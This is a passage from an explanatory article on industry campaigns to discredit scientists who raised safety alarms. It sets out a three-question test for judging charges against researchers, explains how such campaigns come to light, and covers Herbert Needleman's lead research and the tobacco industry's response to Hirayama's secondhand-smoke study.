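# Corporate campaigns to discredit scientists who raised safety alarms

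## What counts as discrediting a scientist, and how it becomes known

A discrediting campaign is an organised effort, paid for or directed by an interested company or industry, to lower trust in a person or body so that their findings count for less. The best-documented cases come from public health and involve lead, cigarettes, the painkiller Vioxx, the diabetes drug Avandia and the weedkiller atrazine. In each case, researchers reported that the product did harm, and its makers tried to discredit them as well as their research. Since about 2020, people who report faults in AI systems have complained of similar treatment by the companies that build them.

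Discrediting a scientist means trying to damage the researcher's standing whatever the merits of the finding. Many hostile responses don't fit this definition. A company that disputes a finding's data, method or interpretation is making a rebuttal, even if it has billions at stake and employs the statisticians who wrote it. Asking who paid for the work, whether the same laboratory has made this sort of mistake before, or whether anyone invented data is relevant scrutiny, because the answers would change how likely the finding is to be true.

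Real disputes can mix rebuttal with attempts to discredit a scientist. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, describes the case of Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who published evidence in *Nature* that DNA from genetically modified corn had spread into traditional Mexican maize. Colleagues at Berkeley publicly challenged the result, and *Nature* withdrew its support for the paper without formally retracting it. Meanwhile, a public relations firm used false identities to attack Chapela on professional mailing lists. The colleagues were offering a rebuttal, possibly a good one, and the false identities have no bearing on whether they were right. Whether the firm's work counts as a discrediting campaign depends on who hired it, which nobody could have learned from reading the mailing lists.

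Delborne uses the term "suppression" for discrediting or silencing a scientist or a claim in ways that violate the accepted standards of science. The term covers more than corporate campaigns, since it also applies to a journal editor who rejects a paper for its politics. Delborne distinguishes attacks by their target. Attackers can go after the data, for instance by refusing access to them, or the scientist's credibility, by alleging activism or exposing embarrassing details of the scientist's private life. They can also try to get the scientist fired, or threaten a public relations attack unless the scientist takes up a different line of research.

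### Three questions to put to a charge

A working test for any single charge against a researcher asks three things:

- If the charge were true, would the finding be less likely to be right?
- Has whoever makes the charge disclosed who they are and who pays them?
- Are the accuser's own data open to checking?

Take an invented toxicologist who reports that an industrial solvent damages the kidneys of rats. Over the following year she faces three accusations.

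Suppose the earliest allegation against a scientist who raised an alarm about a solvent is that her analysis code swapped the treated and untreated animals in one batch. If it did, her result may vanish, so the allegation bears directly on her finding. If the solvent maker's statisticians sign the allegation and post their corrected code, they have written a rebuttal, and she should answer it. Now suppose the same allegation appears in the newsletter of a consumer institute that the solvent maker secretly funds, and the institute will not release its reanalysis. The institute is then a third-party ally, a person or group that speaks for a company's position while appearing independent of it. The allegation is just as relevant as before and may well be true, so it should not be dismissed. The secret funding and unreleased reanalysis only affect how much trust it deserves until somebody reruns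 the code.

The next claim is that a rival solvent maker secretly paid for her study. The funding doesn't change what happened to the rats' kidneys, so the claim cannot refute the finding, but it should lower a reader's confidence. In a made-up example, a reader who has seen the study puts the odds that the solvent is harmful at four to one. If laboratories funded by a rival raise false alarms twice as often as other laboratories and detect real hazards equally often, the odds fall to two to one, which lowers the probability of harm from 80% to about 67%. A funding charge is relevant, but usually less so than a serious coding error.

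The last accusation is that she went through a messy divorce. Divorced toxicologists presumably raise false alarms no more often than married ones, so the odds stay where they were. The accuser may sign his name, and the court file may be open to anyone who cares to read it. None of that helps, because the answer to the relevance question was no. (There is one way it could become yes. If her former husband testified that she had made up the rat data, the charge would be fabrication, which along with falsification and plagiarism counts as scientific misconduct, and the divorce would merely be where it came out.)

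The psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Dorothy Bishop had already raised questions about disclosure and openness in a 2016 comment in *Nature*, which offered "red flags" for telling healthy debate from harassment. According to The Publication Plan's *Harassment* (2016), they wanted readers to examine the expertise, conflicts of interest, transparency and track record of both the author and the critic. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, Lewandowsky called this a form of triage and stressed that the flags were not definite criteria. He was partly worried about openness itself, because researchers in contested fields had faced endless freedom-of-information requests and demands for data that were already public.

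The statistician Andrew Gelman thought most of the flags reasonable but objected to treating the promotion of work before peer review as a warning sign. Gelman (2016) argued in *Will transparency damage science* that what matters is whether the details are available for others to check. The three questions therefore leave out peer review and credentials, since an amateur can find a coding error. *Transparency much more complex*, a harsher reply to *Nature*, said that the whole framing was simplistic, reduced hard topics to dichotomies, and rested on testimonials from a narrow range of invited experts. The complaint about dichotomies applies to any short test, including this one. The toxicologist's funding, for example, can't be judged with a yes or no, and disclosure can be partial too.

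The three questions apply to one charge at a time, so they cannot identify a campaign whose charges are all relevant and true. A 1985 Philip Morris International text, reprinted in WHO (2017), includes the line "Possibly too, we can discredit our critics" and the expectation that some digging would turn up "anomalies which we can exploit". Anyone who pays people to search a researcher's whole career will probably find something to use against the researcher, and it may be true.

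The social scientist Brian Martin proposed a "double standard test" for suppression, which Delborne adopts. It compares the dissident's treatment with that of other scientists with similar records. If a researcher misses a promotion for publishing too little, *Advice for dissident scholars* suggests checking whether colleagues with the same number of publications were promoted. Delborne's example is David Lewis, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency who questioned the safety of spreading sewage sludge on land. Sludge industry representatives pressed the agency to stop his funding and produced material attacking his credibility, which an agency official passed around. The agency then denied him a promotion after applying ethics rules about the print size of a disclaimer. The Department of Labor found the decision discriminatory and unlawful. Martin thinks nobody can ever finally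 prove suppression, even with this test.

### How campaigns come to light

An outsider can often judge whether a charge against a scientist is relevant. Finding out who is behind it is much harder, because a company that quietly hires people to attack its critics has no reason to disclose it. The evidence usually emerges years later, through lawsuits, court-ordered archives, legislative inquiries, or leaks.

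Lawsuits are the most important way these campaigns come to light. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. For example, a patient who blames a drug for a heart attack can ask the maker for its emails about the drug's risks, and the maker must search its files and hand over what matches the request, except confidential communications with its lawyers. Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues (2014), in *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research*, collected 361 health studies that relied on internal company papers. In 350 of them (97%), the papers came from litigation. Tobacco accounted for 325 of the studies and drug companies for only 20. Two of the drug-company studies used files that companies had opened voluntarily, and both were histories, one of the origins of ecstasy at the German company Merck and the other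 of the development of a diuretic at Merck Sharp & Dohme, a separate American company.

Legal discovery is almost the only source of evidence of intent. The case of Neurontin, a Pfizer drug, illustrates this, although it concerns the handling of results rather than the treatment of a critic. One trial of the drug for diabetic nerve pain had found no statistically significant benefit. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* reproduces an email in which a senior marketing manager wrote that marketing was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". To outsiders, the delay in publication might have looked like ordinary slowness.

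Companies often hand over documents in discovery on condition of confidentiality, and the public then sees them only if a lawyer uses them in open court, a judge unseals them, a settlement requires their release, or somebody leaks them. Wieland and colleagues found that one article on the antidepressant Paxil relied on an expert's report, which was based on three days of reading files at the manufacturer's headquarters. Outsiders can read the report but not the files. Three other drug studies cited websites that had stopped working by 2013.

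The tobacco archive is the main exception, and it grew so large because of a leak, two legal settlements and a court ruling. According to the Industry Documents Library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1994. A set reached Stanton Glantz, a UCSF professor, who gave it to the university library. The company sued to have the papers removed and lost. In 1998 a settlement with the state of Minnesota required the companies to put millions of documents into public depositories, and a further settlement with 46 states made them publish documents on their own websites. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by misleading the public about smoking, and they had to keep releasing litigation documents until 2021. The Industry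 Documents Library now also holds papers from the opioid, drug, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries.

A full archive lets a historian read what came before and after a damning memo, which a trial exhibit does not. But even this archive has holes:

- Companies withhold papers as privileged legal communications. The research in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, on Philip Morris, ran into many of these, and the papers it did find on the company's efforts to understand addiction stopped in 2006.
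- Tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* treats its own findings as a conservative account.
- Companies that nobody sued are missing. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* could say little for this reason about Imperial Tobacco, JTI or Swedish Match, and most of the papers it retrieved dated from before 2002.

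Legislators can investigate a company that no one has taken to court. A committee of the US Congress can demand documents and question executives, and an inquiry by the Senate Finance Committee is a main source for the Avandia case. But the committee chooses both the target and which excerpts to publish, and no judge hears the company's side first.

Leaks are useful for studying recent events. Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024), in *Keep it a secret*, studied 24 documents from 2012 to 2020 that came from a former employee of Philip Morris Japan. According to the documents, the company had paid for a study of smoking cessation at Kyoto University through a contract research firm. Braznell and colleagues checked names against university websites and professional profiles, then searched literature databases and trial registers, and found no public record of the company's part in the study.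 Outside checks like these make a leak usable. Still, 24 documents from one office are limited evidence, and someone with a grievance may have selected them.

Plaintiffs' lawyers also influence which documents become known, and this bias matters most for the drug cases. They look for proof of what a company knew or intended. A memo proposing to go after a researcher becomes an exhibit, while the reply telling its author to drop the idea may go unseen unless the defence produces it. In the Minnesota tobacco case, the state's attorneys singled out about 380,000 of some 27 million pages, or roughly 1.4%, as key to the trial. Scholars who write about such documents have often worked for plaintiffs too. Wieland and colleagues list articles on Vioxx, Neurontin and other drugs by people who had served as experts or consultants for plaintiffs, and all nine studies examining drug companies' research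 methods were critical of the company. The Neurontin study discloses that one of its authors was an expert witness for the plaintiffs' lawyers, who supplied the documents, and acknowledges that other company documents, which were unavailable, could add to the picture.

These problems do not make the memos forgeries. Legal privilege and shredding also hide the documents that would look worst, so nobody can say in general whether the surviving record makes companies look better or worse than they were. An internal document is strong evidence that someone at the company proposed an action, weaker evidence that the company took it, and no evidence that it worked. Where a company has given its own account, that account should be presented alongside the document.

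### Being attacked and being right

A company's attack on a scientist is weak evidence that the scientist was right, because the company has almost as much reason to fear a false alarm as a true one. Both reduce sales. Delborne illustrates the general point with parapsychology. Sociologists who studied that field in the 1970s found that its researchers often met double standards when they sought publication, legitimacy or funding. By Martin's test, those double standards point to suppression, but they are not evidence of telepathy. Delborne adds that some claims deserve resistance, such as the claim that condoms do not help prevent the spread of HIV. Early research on the dangers of smoking also met resistance, largely from researchers with tobacco money, but in that case the critics were wrong.

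A researcher who made a real error or behaved badly may still have been the target of a paid campaign, and that does not excuse the campaign. Each case that follows therefore needs separate verdicts on what the company did to the researcher and how well the finding has held up since.

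## The lead industry and Herbert Needleman

Stories about the lead industry threatening researchers go back to at least the 1940s, though some rest on little evidence. Needleman (1992), in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, wrote that a trade group, the Lead Industries Association, threatened the neurologist Randolph Byers with a million-dollar lawsuit. Byers had suggested in 1943 that undiagnosed lead poisoning might be causing some children's trouble at school. Needleman also wrote that the industry vilified Clair Patterson, the geochemist who worked out the age of the earth, as a crank and threatened his career. He cites Byers's memoirs for the lawsuit and a personal communication for Patterson, so both stories probably come from the men themselves. There is better evidence that the industry influenced official science. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial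 Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, several panel members and consultants who worked on a 1972 National Research Council report on airborne lead had ties to oil and lead-additive companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not rely on the report, but the lead industry used it in public relations to claim that lead in petrol posed no health concern.

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and child psychiatrist, had personal reasons to distrust the industry. As a medical student he spent a summer as a labourer at a DuPont plant in New Jersey, where a veteran worker pointed out some slow, clumsy older men who had been poisoned while making tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive. In the early 1970s he presented early results at a conference in Amsterdam, where representatives of petrol and additive companies attacked any speaker who reported harm at low doses.

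### The 1979 tooth study

Nobody doubted that high doses of lead could damage a child's brain. In *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning*, Lanphear (2007) recalls that in the 1960s American hospitals admitted thousands of children a year with lead encephalopathy, a brain disease, and about one in four died. Needleman wanted to know whether lead also harmed children who had no symptoms.

Needleman needed a record of children's past lead exposure. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Philadelphia Tooth Fairy Project* explains that blood lead reflects only recent exposure, while bones hold lead for years. Teeth do too, and children lose their baby teeth naturally. In 1972, Needleman had shown that inner-city children in Philadelphia had more lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, than suburban children did.

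For the larger study, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in March 1979, Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from first- and second-graders in two towns near Boston. They picked out the children in roughly the top and bottom tenths for dentine lead, then excluded those with a history of head injury or other conditions that might have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to lead. That left 58 high-lead and 100 low-lead children. Examiners who did not know which group each child was in gave them the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Revised, a standard IQ test. The low-lead group averaged 106.6 and the high-lead group 102.1, a gap of 4.5 points.

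High-lead children might come from poorer homes, so the researchers compared the groups on 39 other variables and adjusted for five: the parents' IQ, the mother's education, her age at the child's birth, her number of pregnancies, and the father's socioeconomic status. The adjustment estimates how much IQ varies with, say, the mother's education, then compares the groups as though their mothers had the same schooling. The IQ difference remained statistically significant. Teachers also rated more than 2,000 children on 11 questions about classroom behaviour, without knowing their lead levels, and reported more problems among children with more lead in their dentine.

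A gap of 4.5 IQ points is small for one child, but a shift of that size across a population would roughly double the number of children with serious learning difficulties. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. Moving the whole curve down by 4.5 points raises that share to about 4.5%.

### What the critics objected to

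About six months after publication, the International Lead Zinc Research Organization, an industry body, began asking for Needleman's original data. He refused, writing that he shared data with "any bona fide scientist" but had seen industry technicians distort good data. His fear was understandable, but his refusal meant that the people with the strongest motive to find a mistake could not look for one until a lawsuit gave their experts access a decade later.

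Needleman's most persistent scientific critic was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. In 1974 she published a paper linking lead to lower IQ in black preschool children on Long Island. After following the children into school, she concluded in a 1981 paper that any effects of low-level lead were "minimal", and she criticised Needleman's study. Needleman replied that her own figures still showed a significant link between school-age blood lead and IQ, which she had attributed to chance. By his account, she began receiving grants from the lead and zinc body shortly after the 1981 paper. The grants therefore don't explain why she first doubted him, though they may have affected what she did later.

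Needleman had left out data on about 100 children, which drew the most serious objection. Sandra Scarr, a University of Virginia psychologist who joined Ernhart in accusing him, claimed that he looked at lead levels and IQ scores and only then "decided in or out for each child" (Newsweek, *Lead Lies and Data Tape*, March 1992). Choosing children that way would ruin the study. For example, if he had dropped five low-lead children who each scored 80, putting them back would lower that group's average from 106.6 to about 105.3 and shrink the gap between the groups from 4.5 points to 3.2.

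Hugh Pitcher, an econometrician who had analysed the data at the EPA, told Newsweek that the reasons for excluding children were in the study's protocol and that the selection came before the researchers knew the children's IQs. Joel Schwartz, a senior EPA scientist, put the 100 children back in. According to Education Week (1992), he said that the conclusions held with those children and other variables included. Schwartz's answer is stronger than Pitcher's because it doesn't depend on anyone's account of when Needleman made his choices.

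Ernhart and Scarr also objected, reasonably, that Needleman should have included each child's age in the statistical model. The WISC-R already scores children against others of the same age, but that adjustment comes from a national sample and may fit one town's eight-year-olds less well than its seven-year-olds. If the high-lead children were also older, which is plausible because lead builds up over time, some of the apparent lead effect could be an age effect. Schwartz added age to the model and told Newsweek that he "found essentially the identical results". W. H. Cherry, a statistician at the University of Waterloo, later used the Newsweek article to teach model selection in *Modelling (Part 7)*.

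Needleman ran many tests, and some results can look significant by chance. At a 5% threshold, 11 unrelated questions about classroom behaviour should produce about half a false positive on average, but nine of the 11 came out significant. The questions overlap, so the nine results aren't separate confirmations, though chance is a poor explanation for them.

The EPA had looked into most of this in the 1980s, when it was revising its limit for lead in air. In 1983 an expert committee that included Scarr judged that Needleman's paper as published neither supported nor refuted the claim that low-level lead harms children's minds, and recommended further analysis. Needleman and the EPA's policy office both reanalysed the data, and the agency's scientific advisers then accepted the results as confirming a "pioneering" study. Needleman thought this review had settled the matter for good. He presents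 it as a vindication and dates it to 1983, but the passage he quotes cites reanalyses from 1984 and 1985, so the favourable verdict must have come later.

### From Midvale to a misconduct complaint

In 1990 a lawyer from the US Department of Justice asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit against three companies over lead pollution at Midvale, Utah. The government was suing under the Superfund Act, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The defence's witnesses included Ernhart and Scarr, who spent two days in Needleman's laboratory going through his raw data and computer printouts. The case settled before trial, and the government received $63 million for the clean-up.

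Needleman learned after the settlement that Ernhart and Scarr had used the visit to write a long document accusing him of unscientific behaviour. He says that David Geneson, a lawyer at the Washington firm Hunton & Williams, forwarded it to the misconduct office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded some of Needleman's work. Defence lawyers in several other lead-damage cases also received it. Hunton & Williams had represented DuPont and Ethyl, two makers of lead additives, in fights over regulation. Ernhart, however, told Education Week that she and another researcher had sent the NIH a letter outlining their concerns.

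Nearly everyone involved had a stake in the dispute. Ernhart acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money from the lead and zinc body for about six years, and had testified for the Lead Industries Association. Newsweek reported that Scarr had also testified for the industry. Needleman was the government's expert at Midvale. He does not mention a fee in his 1992 article, but expert witnesses normally charge one. He was also a leading campaigner for tighter lead standards and had founded the Alliance to End Childhood Lead Poisoning.

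The NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman was a professor, to look into the charges, and the university notified him in October 1991. That December, a three-member panel reported that it had found "no evidence of fraud, falsification or plagiarism" but was "not able at this time to exclude" misconduct in the form of misrepresentation. In its report, which Newsweek obtained, the panel attributed the problems with his selection of children to "a lack of scientific rigor rather than the presence of scientific misconduct". The panel also called his statistical model "questionable", and the university opened a full investigation.

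Needleman asked that the hearing board include experts in toxicology and epidemiology, that two members with links to his accusers be replaced, and that the hearings be open to the press. The dean refused all three requests. Universities usually say that closed hearings protect the accused, but Needleman pointed out that he, the accused, wanted them open. The faculty assembly voted unanimously to support him, almost 400 scientists signed a petition, and he sued the university and the NIH in federal court. The university relented and held its first public misconduct hearing.

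The hearing of 13 and 14 April 1992 must have produced hundreds of pages of testimony, and Needleman's article quotes the parts that suited him, but those exchanges are damaging to his accusers. When he asked Ernhart who was paying her legal bills, she refused to answer. A newspaper reported the next day that a trust fund was covering both accusers' costs and that neither knew who had contributed. Ernhart agreed that it was better to include age in the model, then called her own 1981 paper, which had left it out, "irrelevant". When asked whether she had decided, before seeing his data, that he misrepresented them, she declined to answer on her lawyer's advice.

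Needleman also showed Ernhart a line of computer code, repeated 24 times in the printouts, that excluded any child with a head injury, a history of lead poisoning, or a first language other than English. Needleman says that this "proved conclusively" that he had set the criteria before the study began, but the code shows only that he applied the same rules to every child, not when he wrote them. His defence on the timing depends on the protocol that Pitcher described.

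Scarr had told a lecture audience the previous October that she and Ernhart thought "the data has been massaged, to put it mildly". At the hearing she said she knew Needleman had the opportunity to select cases by their results, but "I don't know what you did". She agreed with the chairman's summary that she had ample grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct.

### The verdicts

On 20 May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of scientific misconduct. But it told Needleman to correct his published accounts of some of his methods and to give his complete data to any interested scholar, according to Pitt Med, the medical school's magazine. The board considered his conclusions robust.

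The federal Office of Research Integrity, which had taken over the NIH's misconduct cases, finished its own review in early 1994 and also found no misconduct. According to Education Week (1994), however, it said that Needleman had misrepresented details of how he conducted his research and had published graphs that misplotted the results. The office's *Annual Report 1994* (1995) records that it accepted the university's report. Needleman had won open hearings, but the annual report also records that in November a federal court dismissed his suit over the government's investigative procedures.

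Each side later described these findings to suit itself. The Alliance to End Childhood Lead Poisoning summarised the federal report in LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) and mentioned criticism of "a few methodological and reporting issues". The columnist Steven Milloy, in Fox News' *Integrity in Science Award Is Neither*, wrote that investigators had found a "pattern of errors, omissions, contradictions and incomplete information" and that the university had found "deliberate misrepresentation" and "substandard science". Milloy was hostile and quoted these phrases without context, but his version fits the order to publish corrections better than the Alliance's does. A reader who knew only the phrase "no misconduct" would think the findings were more favourable to Needleman than they were.

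Under the three-question test, the claim that Needleman picked children after seeing their scores was highly relevant, because it would have undermined the result if true. His accusers signed their names to the claim but did not disclose who was paying their lawyers, and apparently didn't know. The data were open to checking by then, and Schwartz's reanalysis answered both this claim and the complaint about age, which was also relevant. Ernhart also told Newsweek that Needleman seemed set on showing harm from lead "no matter what". A determined researcher may well cut corners, but once a reanalysis has included the missing children and found the same effect, his determination gives almost no further reason to doubt the result.

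The test also applies to Needleman, who said the lead industry was attacking him. The industry's money was relevant to how much trust Ernhart and Scarr deserved, but Schwartz still had to run the numbers to find out whether age belonged in the model. Needleman did badly on the third question for years because he decided who counted as a bona fide scientist and could see his data.

### A duty to report, or a weapon

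Ernhart and Scarr denied that they had harassed anyone. They set out their case with Geneson in a research ethics journal, in *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson, 1993). They said that scientists have "a primary obligation to promote integrity in research", which includes a duty to report signs of misconduct to agencies with the power to examine the evidence. "We became whistleblowers", they wrote. The article lists Geneson's law firm under his name, so the connection was public by then. Scarr and Ernhart later accused Needleman, in *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, of answering investigations with "sarcasm and innuendoes about the honesty and character of investigators".

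Their argument has some merit. A critic who suspects that a paper misdescribes its methods often can't prove it in a journal, because the evidence is in the author's files, but Ernhart and Scarr had seen Needleman's. The federal office later agreed that he had misrepresented some of his procedures, and the complaint led to corrections and the release of his data. Someone without lead industry funding might have reported the same things and deserved thanks for it.

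Needleman thought the misconduct system had let companies turn an ordinary scientific dispute into a prosecution. He believed commercial interests could "rather easily" exploit a federal investigation to cloud the evidence about a poison, slow regulation and keep a researcher too busy to do research. He wanted accusers to put specific charges in writing and the accused to have a lawyer, the right to cross-examine, and an open hearing on request.

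The dispute got so far partly because of how the government defined misconduct. The definition covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but also "other practices that seriously deviate from those that are commonly accepted". It excluded honest differences in interpreting data. In her lecture, Scarr complained of "significant deviations from normal scientific practice", which is close to the catch-all phrase. A dispute over which children to include can be misconduct or an honest difference, depending on whether the researcher was honest, and only an investigation can establish that.

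An investigation can harm scientists even when it clears them. For *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, Goodman interviewed ten cleared scientists, most of whom thought the system was too ready to presume guilt. Needleman said he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending. About 70% of the cases that reached the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) ended with the accused cleared. The complaints in those cases weren't necessarily malicious, since an honest person can be wrong about what happened in someone else's laboratory.

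Four facts make the complaint against Needleman look more like an attack on him than an act of duty. The EPA's advisers had already considered similar charges. The accusers' lawyer came from a firm that had worked for lead companies, and anonymous donors paid the bills. The complaint went to defence lawyers in other lead cases, who had no role in policing research. And when Scarr had to state her accusation in public, she weakened it to a suspicion. Nobody has produced a memo in which a lead company orders the complaint, so the case for calling it a discrediting campaign is circumstantial. The case is still strong, and it would hold even if Ernhart and Scarr were sincere.

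By 1991 the United States had removed nearly all the lead from its petrol, and Schwartz told Newsweek, "We don't even use Needleman's study anymore", because later research had found effects at lower levels. Discrediting the study would probably have changed little about regulation by then, but companies facing clean-up bills and lawsuits could still have gained a great deal from discrediting Needleman himself, who might testify in those lawsuits.

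A scientist can be removed over a milder accusation without any hearing. Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008) describes how the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, asked the EPA in 2007 to drop the toxicologist Deborah Rice from a panel reviewing a flame retardant. The council cited her testimony to Maine legislators in favour of phasing out the chemical. The EPA dismissed her and deleted her comments from its report. Needleman discloses that he was Rice's friend. It is fair to ask about a panel chair's prior testimony, but the agency could have disclosed it and left her comments in for readers to judge.

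### Lead and IQ since the complaint

Research on low-level lead continued while the accusations against Needleman were unresolved. In 1990 he had published a follow-up of 132 of the children he had tested, by then young adults. Those with high dentine lead were about seven times as likely to have dropped out of high school, although the sample was so small that the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 41. Other researchers' data provided more convincing evidence. In 1994, Stuart Pocock and colleagues combined 26 studies and estimated that doubling blood lead from 10 to 20 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of one to two IQ points. They warned that confounding could still explain some of the association.

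Bruce Lanphear led the best-known pooled analysis, published in 2005 with Needleman as a co-author. It used individual records from 1,333 children in seven long-term studies, including the Cleveland study that Ernhart had run. As blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by 3.9 points. It fell another 1.9 points between 10 and 20 micrograms, and 1.1 points between 20 and 30. The loss per microgram was therefore greatest at levels that regulators had once considered safe. Kenny Crump and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2013, found some errors, and broadly confirmed the result.

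In 2001 the psychologist Alan Kaufman checked 26 of the better studies for five known weaknesses and argued that they had not proved IQ loss at low levels of lead. Other researchers objected that he had sorted the studies into positive and negative results instead of pooling them to estimate the size of the effect. Studies of children cannot settle the matter alone, because researchers cannot randomly assign children to swallow lead. Rice and others gave controlled doses to monkeys, which have no parental IQ or family income to adjust for, and found lasting learning problems at low levels. Together, the evidence supports Needleman's main finding and his rough estimate of the size of the effect.

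American limits on lead began before Needleman's 1979 paper and cannot all be credited to it. Congress restricted lead paint in federally supported housing in 1971, and the government banned it from household paint in 1978. The EPA issued its first rules for reducing lead in petrol in 1973 and cut the permitted amount by about 90% in 1985 and 1986. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which gave car makers a reason to want it removed from petrol. Average blood lead in American children fell by an estimated 78% between 1976 and 1991, according to a box by Liza Gross printed with Needleman's 2008 article. Gross credits his work for the fall, but it was at most one cause among several.

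In 1991 the US Centers for Disease Control lowered the blood lead level at which it considered a child at risk from 25 micrograms per decilitre to 10. Needleman was among the experts who drafted the new standard. The agency lowered the level to 5 in May 2012 (Rosner and Markowitz 2012) and to 3.5 in 2021. Also in 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Many American houses built before 1978 still have lead paint on their walls.

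## Cigarette makers against Takeshi Hirayama, Stanton Glantz and Jeffrey Wigand

Nobody found out who paid the legal bills of Herbert Needleman's accusers. The cigarette companies' payments are much easier to trace because lawsuits made the invoices public, some of which list an hourly rate. The companies went after Stanton Glantz, a California professor who kept publishing research that was awkward for them; Jeffrey Wigand, who had run the laboratory at one of their own firms; and a study by the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama. Many of the scholars who have since studied the company papers also campaign against smoking, including Glantz.

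### Hirayama's study of wives

Takeshi Hirayama headed the epidemiology division at Japan's National Cancer Centre Research Institute. In late 1965, at the time of the national census, he sent nurses and midwives to interview nearly every resident aged 40 or over in 29 health districts, about 265,000 people. They asked about smoking, drinking, diet and work. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, put the response rate at 94.8%. Each year his team dropped anyone who had moved away and checked the rest against death records.

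*Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (Hirayama, 1981) alarmed the industry. Hirayama followed 91,540 married women who said they did not smoke, grouped by the smoking habits their husbands had separately reported to interviewers. By the end of 1979, 174 of the women had died of lung cancer.

| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 a year, adjusted for age and occupation | Risk ratio |
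|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1 to 19 a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

Over 14 years, those rates mean about 120 deaths among 100,000 wives of non-smokers and about 250 among 100,000 wives of heavy smokers. Hirayama also checked whether smokers' wives led unhealthier lives, which should have raised their death rates from other diseases too. But the husbands' smoking made no difference to the wives' deaths from stomach cancer, cervical cancer or heart disease. The husbands' drinking made no significant difference to the wives' lung cancer.

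The study had real weaknesses. A husband's cigarettes are only a rough guide to how much smoke his wife breathes, and with 32 deaths in the comparison group, the ratio for heavy smokers' wives could have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.1. The most serious objection was that some wives might have lied about not smoking. Their own cigarettes would raise their risk, and because smokers tend to marry smokers, secret smokers would be more common among smokers' wives. This would make the husbands' smoke look more dangerous than it was. Lawrence Garfinkel, an American Cancer Society researcher, had found little or no link in his own large cohort, and he suggested that Japanese women were more likely than American women to hide their smoking.

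Secret smoking among the wives could easily have inflated Hirayama's result, but a rough calculation suggests it would have to be very common to explain all of it. Hirayama put a smoker's risk of lung cancer at about 3.8 times a non-smoker's. If secondhand smoke does nothing and a share *p* of a group of wives smoke secretly, the group's risk ratio is 1 + 2.8*p*. To produce Hirayama's figures, about 39% of the heavy smokers' wives and 22% of the lighter smokers' wives would have to be secret smokers, while none of the non-smokers' wives were. That is about a fifth of all the women who said they didn't smoke.

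### Mantel and the advertisements

The Tobacco Institute, the American industry's lobbying and public relations body, commissioned a critique of Hirayama's study from the statistician Nathan Mantel. He was a shrewd choice because Hirayama had used a method named after Mantel to test the trend in his data. Mantel said that Hirayama had misapplied it. Hirayama's short paper didn't include enough figures for readers to check this, but he had published fuller ones in a Japanese journal. According to Yano's *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited*, a recalculation from those figures confirmed the original analysis.

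Mantel's critique had the form of a rebuttal, in that he signed it, it dealt with the statistics, and others could check it. The Institute then used it in a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, along with a description of Garfinkel's study that Ong and Glantz call "cleverly worded" in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*. The advertisements reached an estimated 80% of Americans, according to a tobacco trade journal. People who saw them in a newspaper were unlikely to look up a Japanese journal. Mantel had addressed his criticisms to the Institute, but the *British Medical Journal*, which had published Hirayama's paper, took the unusual step of printing them so that Hirayama could answer in front of other scientists. In Australia, a consumer federation sued the local Tobacco Institute over similar advertising and won on the grounds that it was false and misleading.

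Some people in the industry apparently thought Hirayama was right. Ong and Glantz quote a Brown & Williamson memorandum of 24 July 1981, which records the view that "Hirayama is a good scientist" and the claim "that Hirayama was correct, that TI [the Tobacco Institute] knew it". Somebody at the company was writing down what other people thought. The memorandum is good evidence that industry scientists privately accepted the result, but weaker evidence that whoever approved the advertisements did. If they did, they were using a respectable statistician's doubts to persuade the public of something they believed to be false.

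### The industry's own study of Japanese wives

Ten years later the companies set out to measure how many Japanese women hid their smoking, a sensible question that an honest study could have helped settle. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero reconstructed the project from 48 internal documents.

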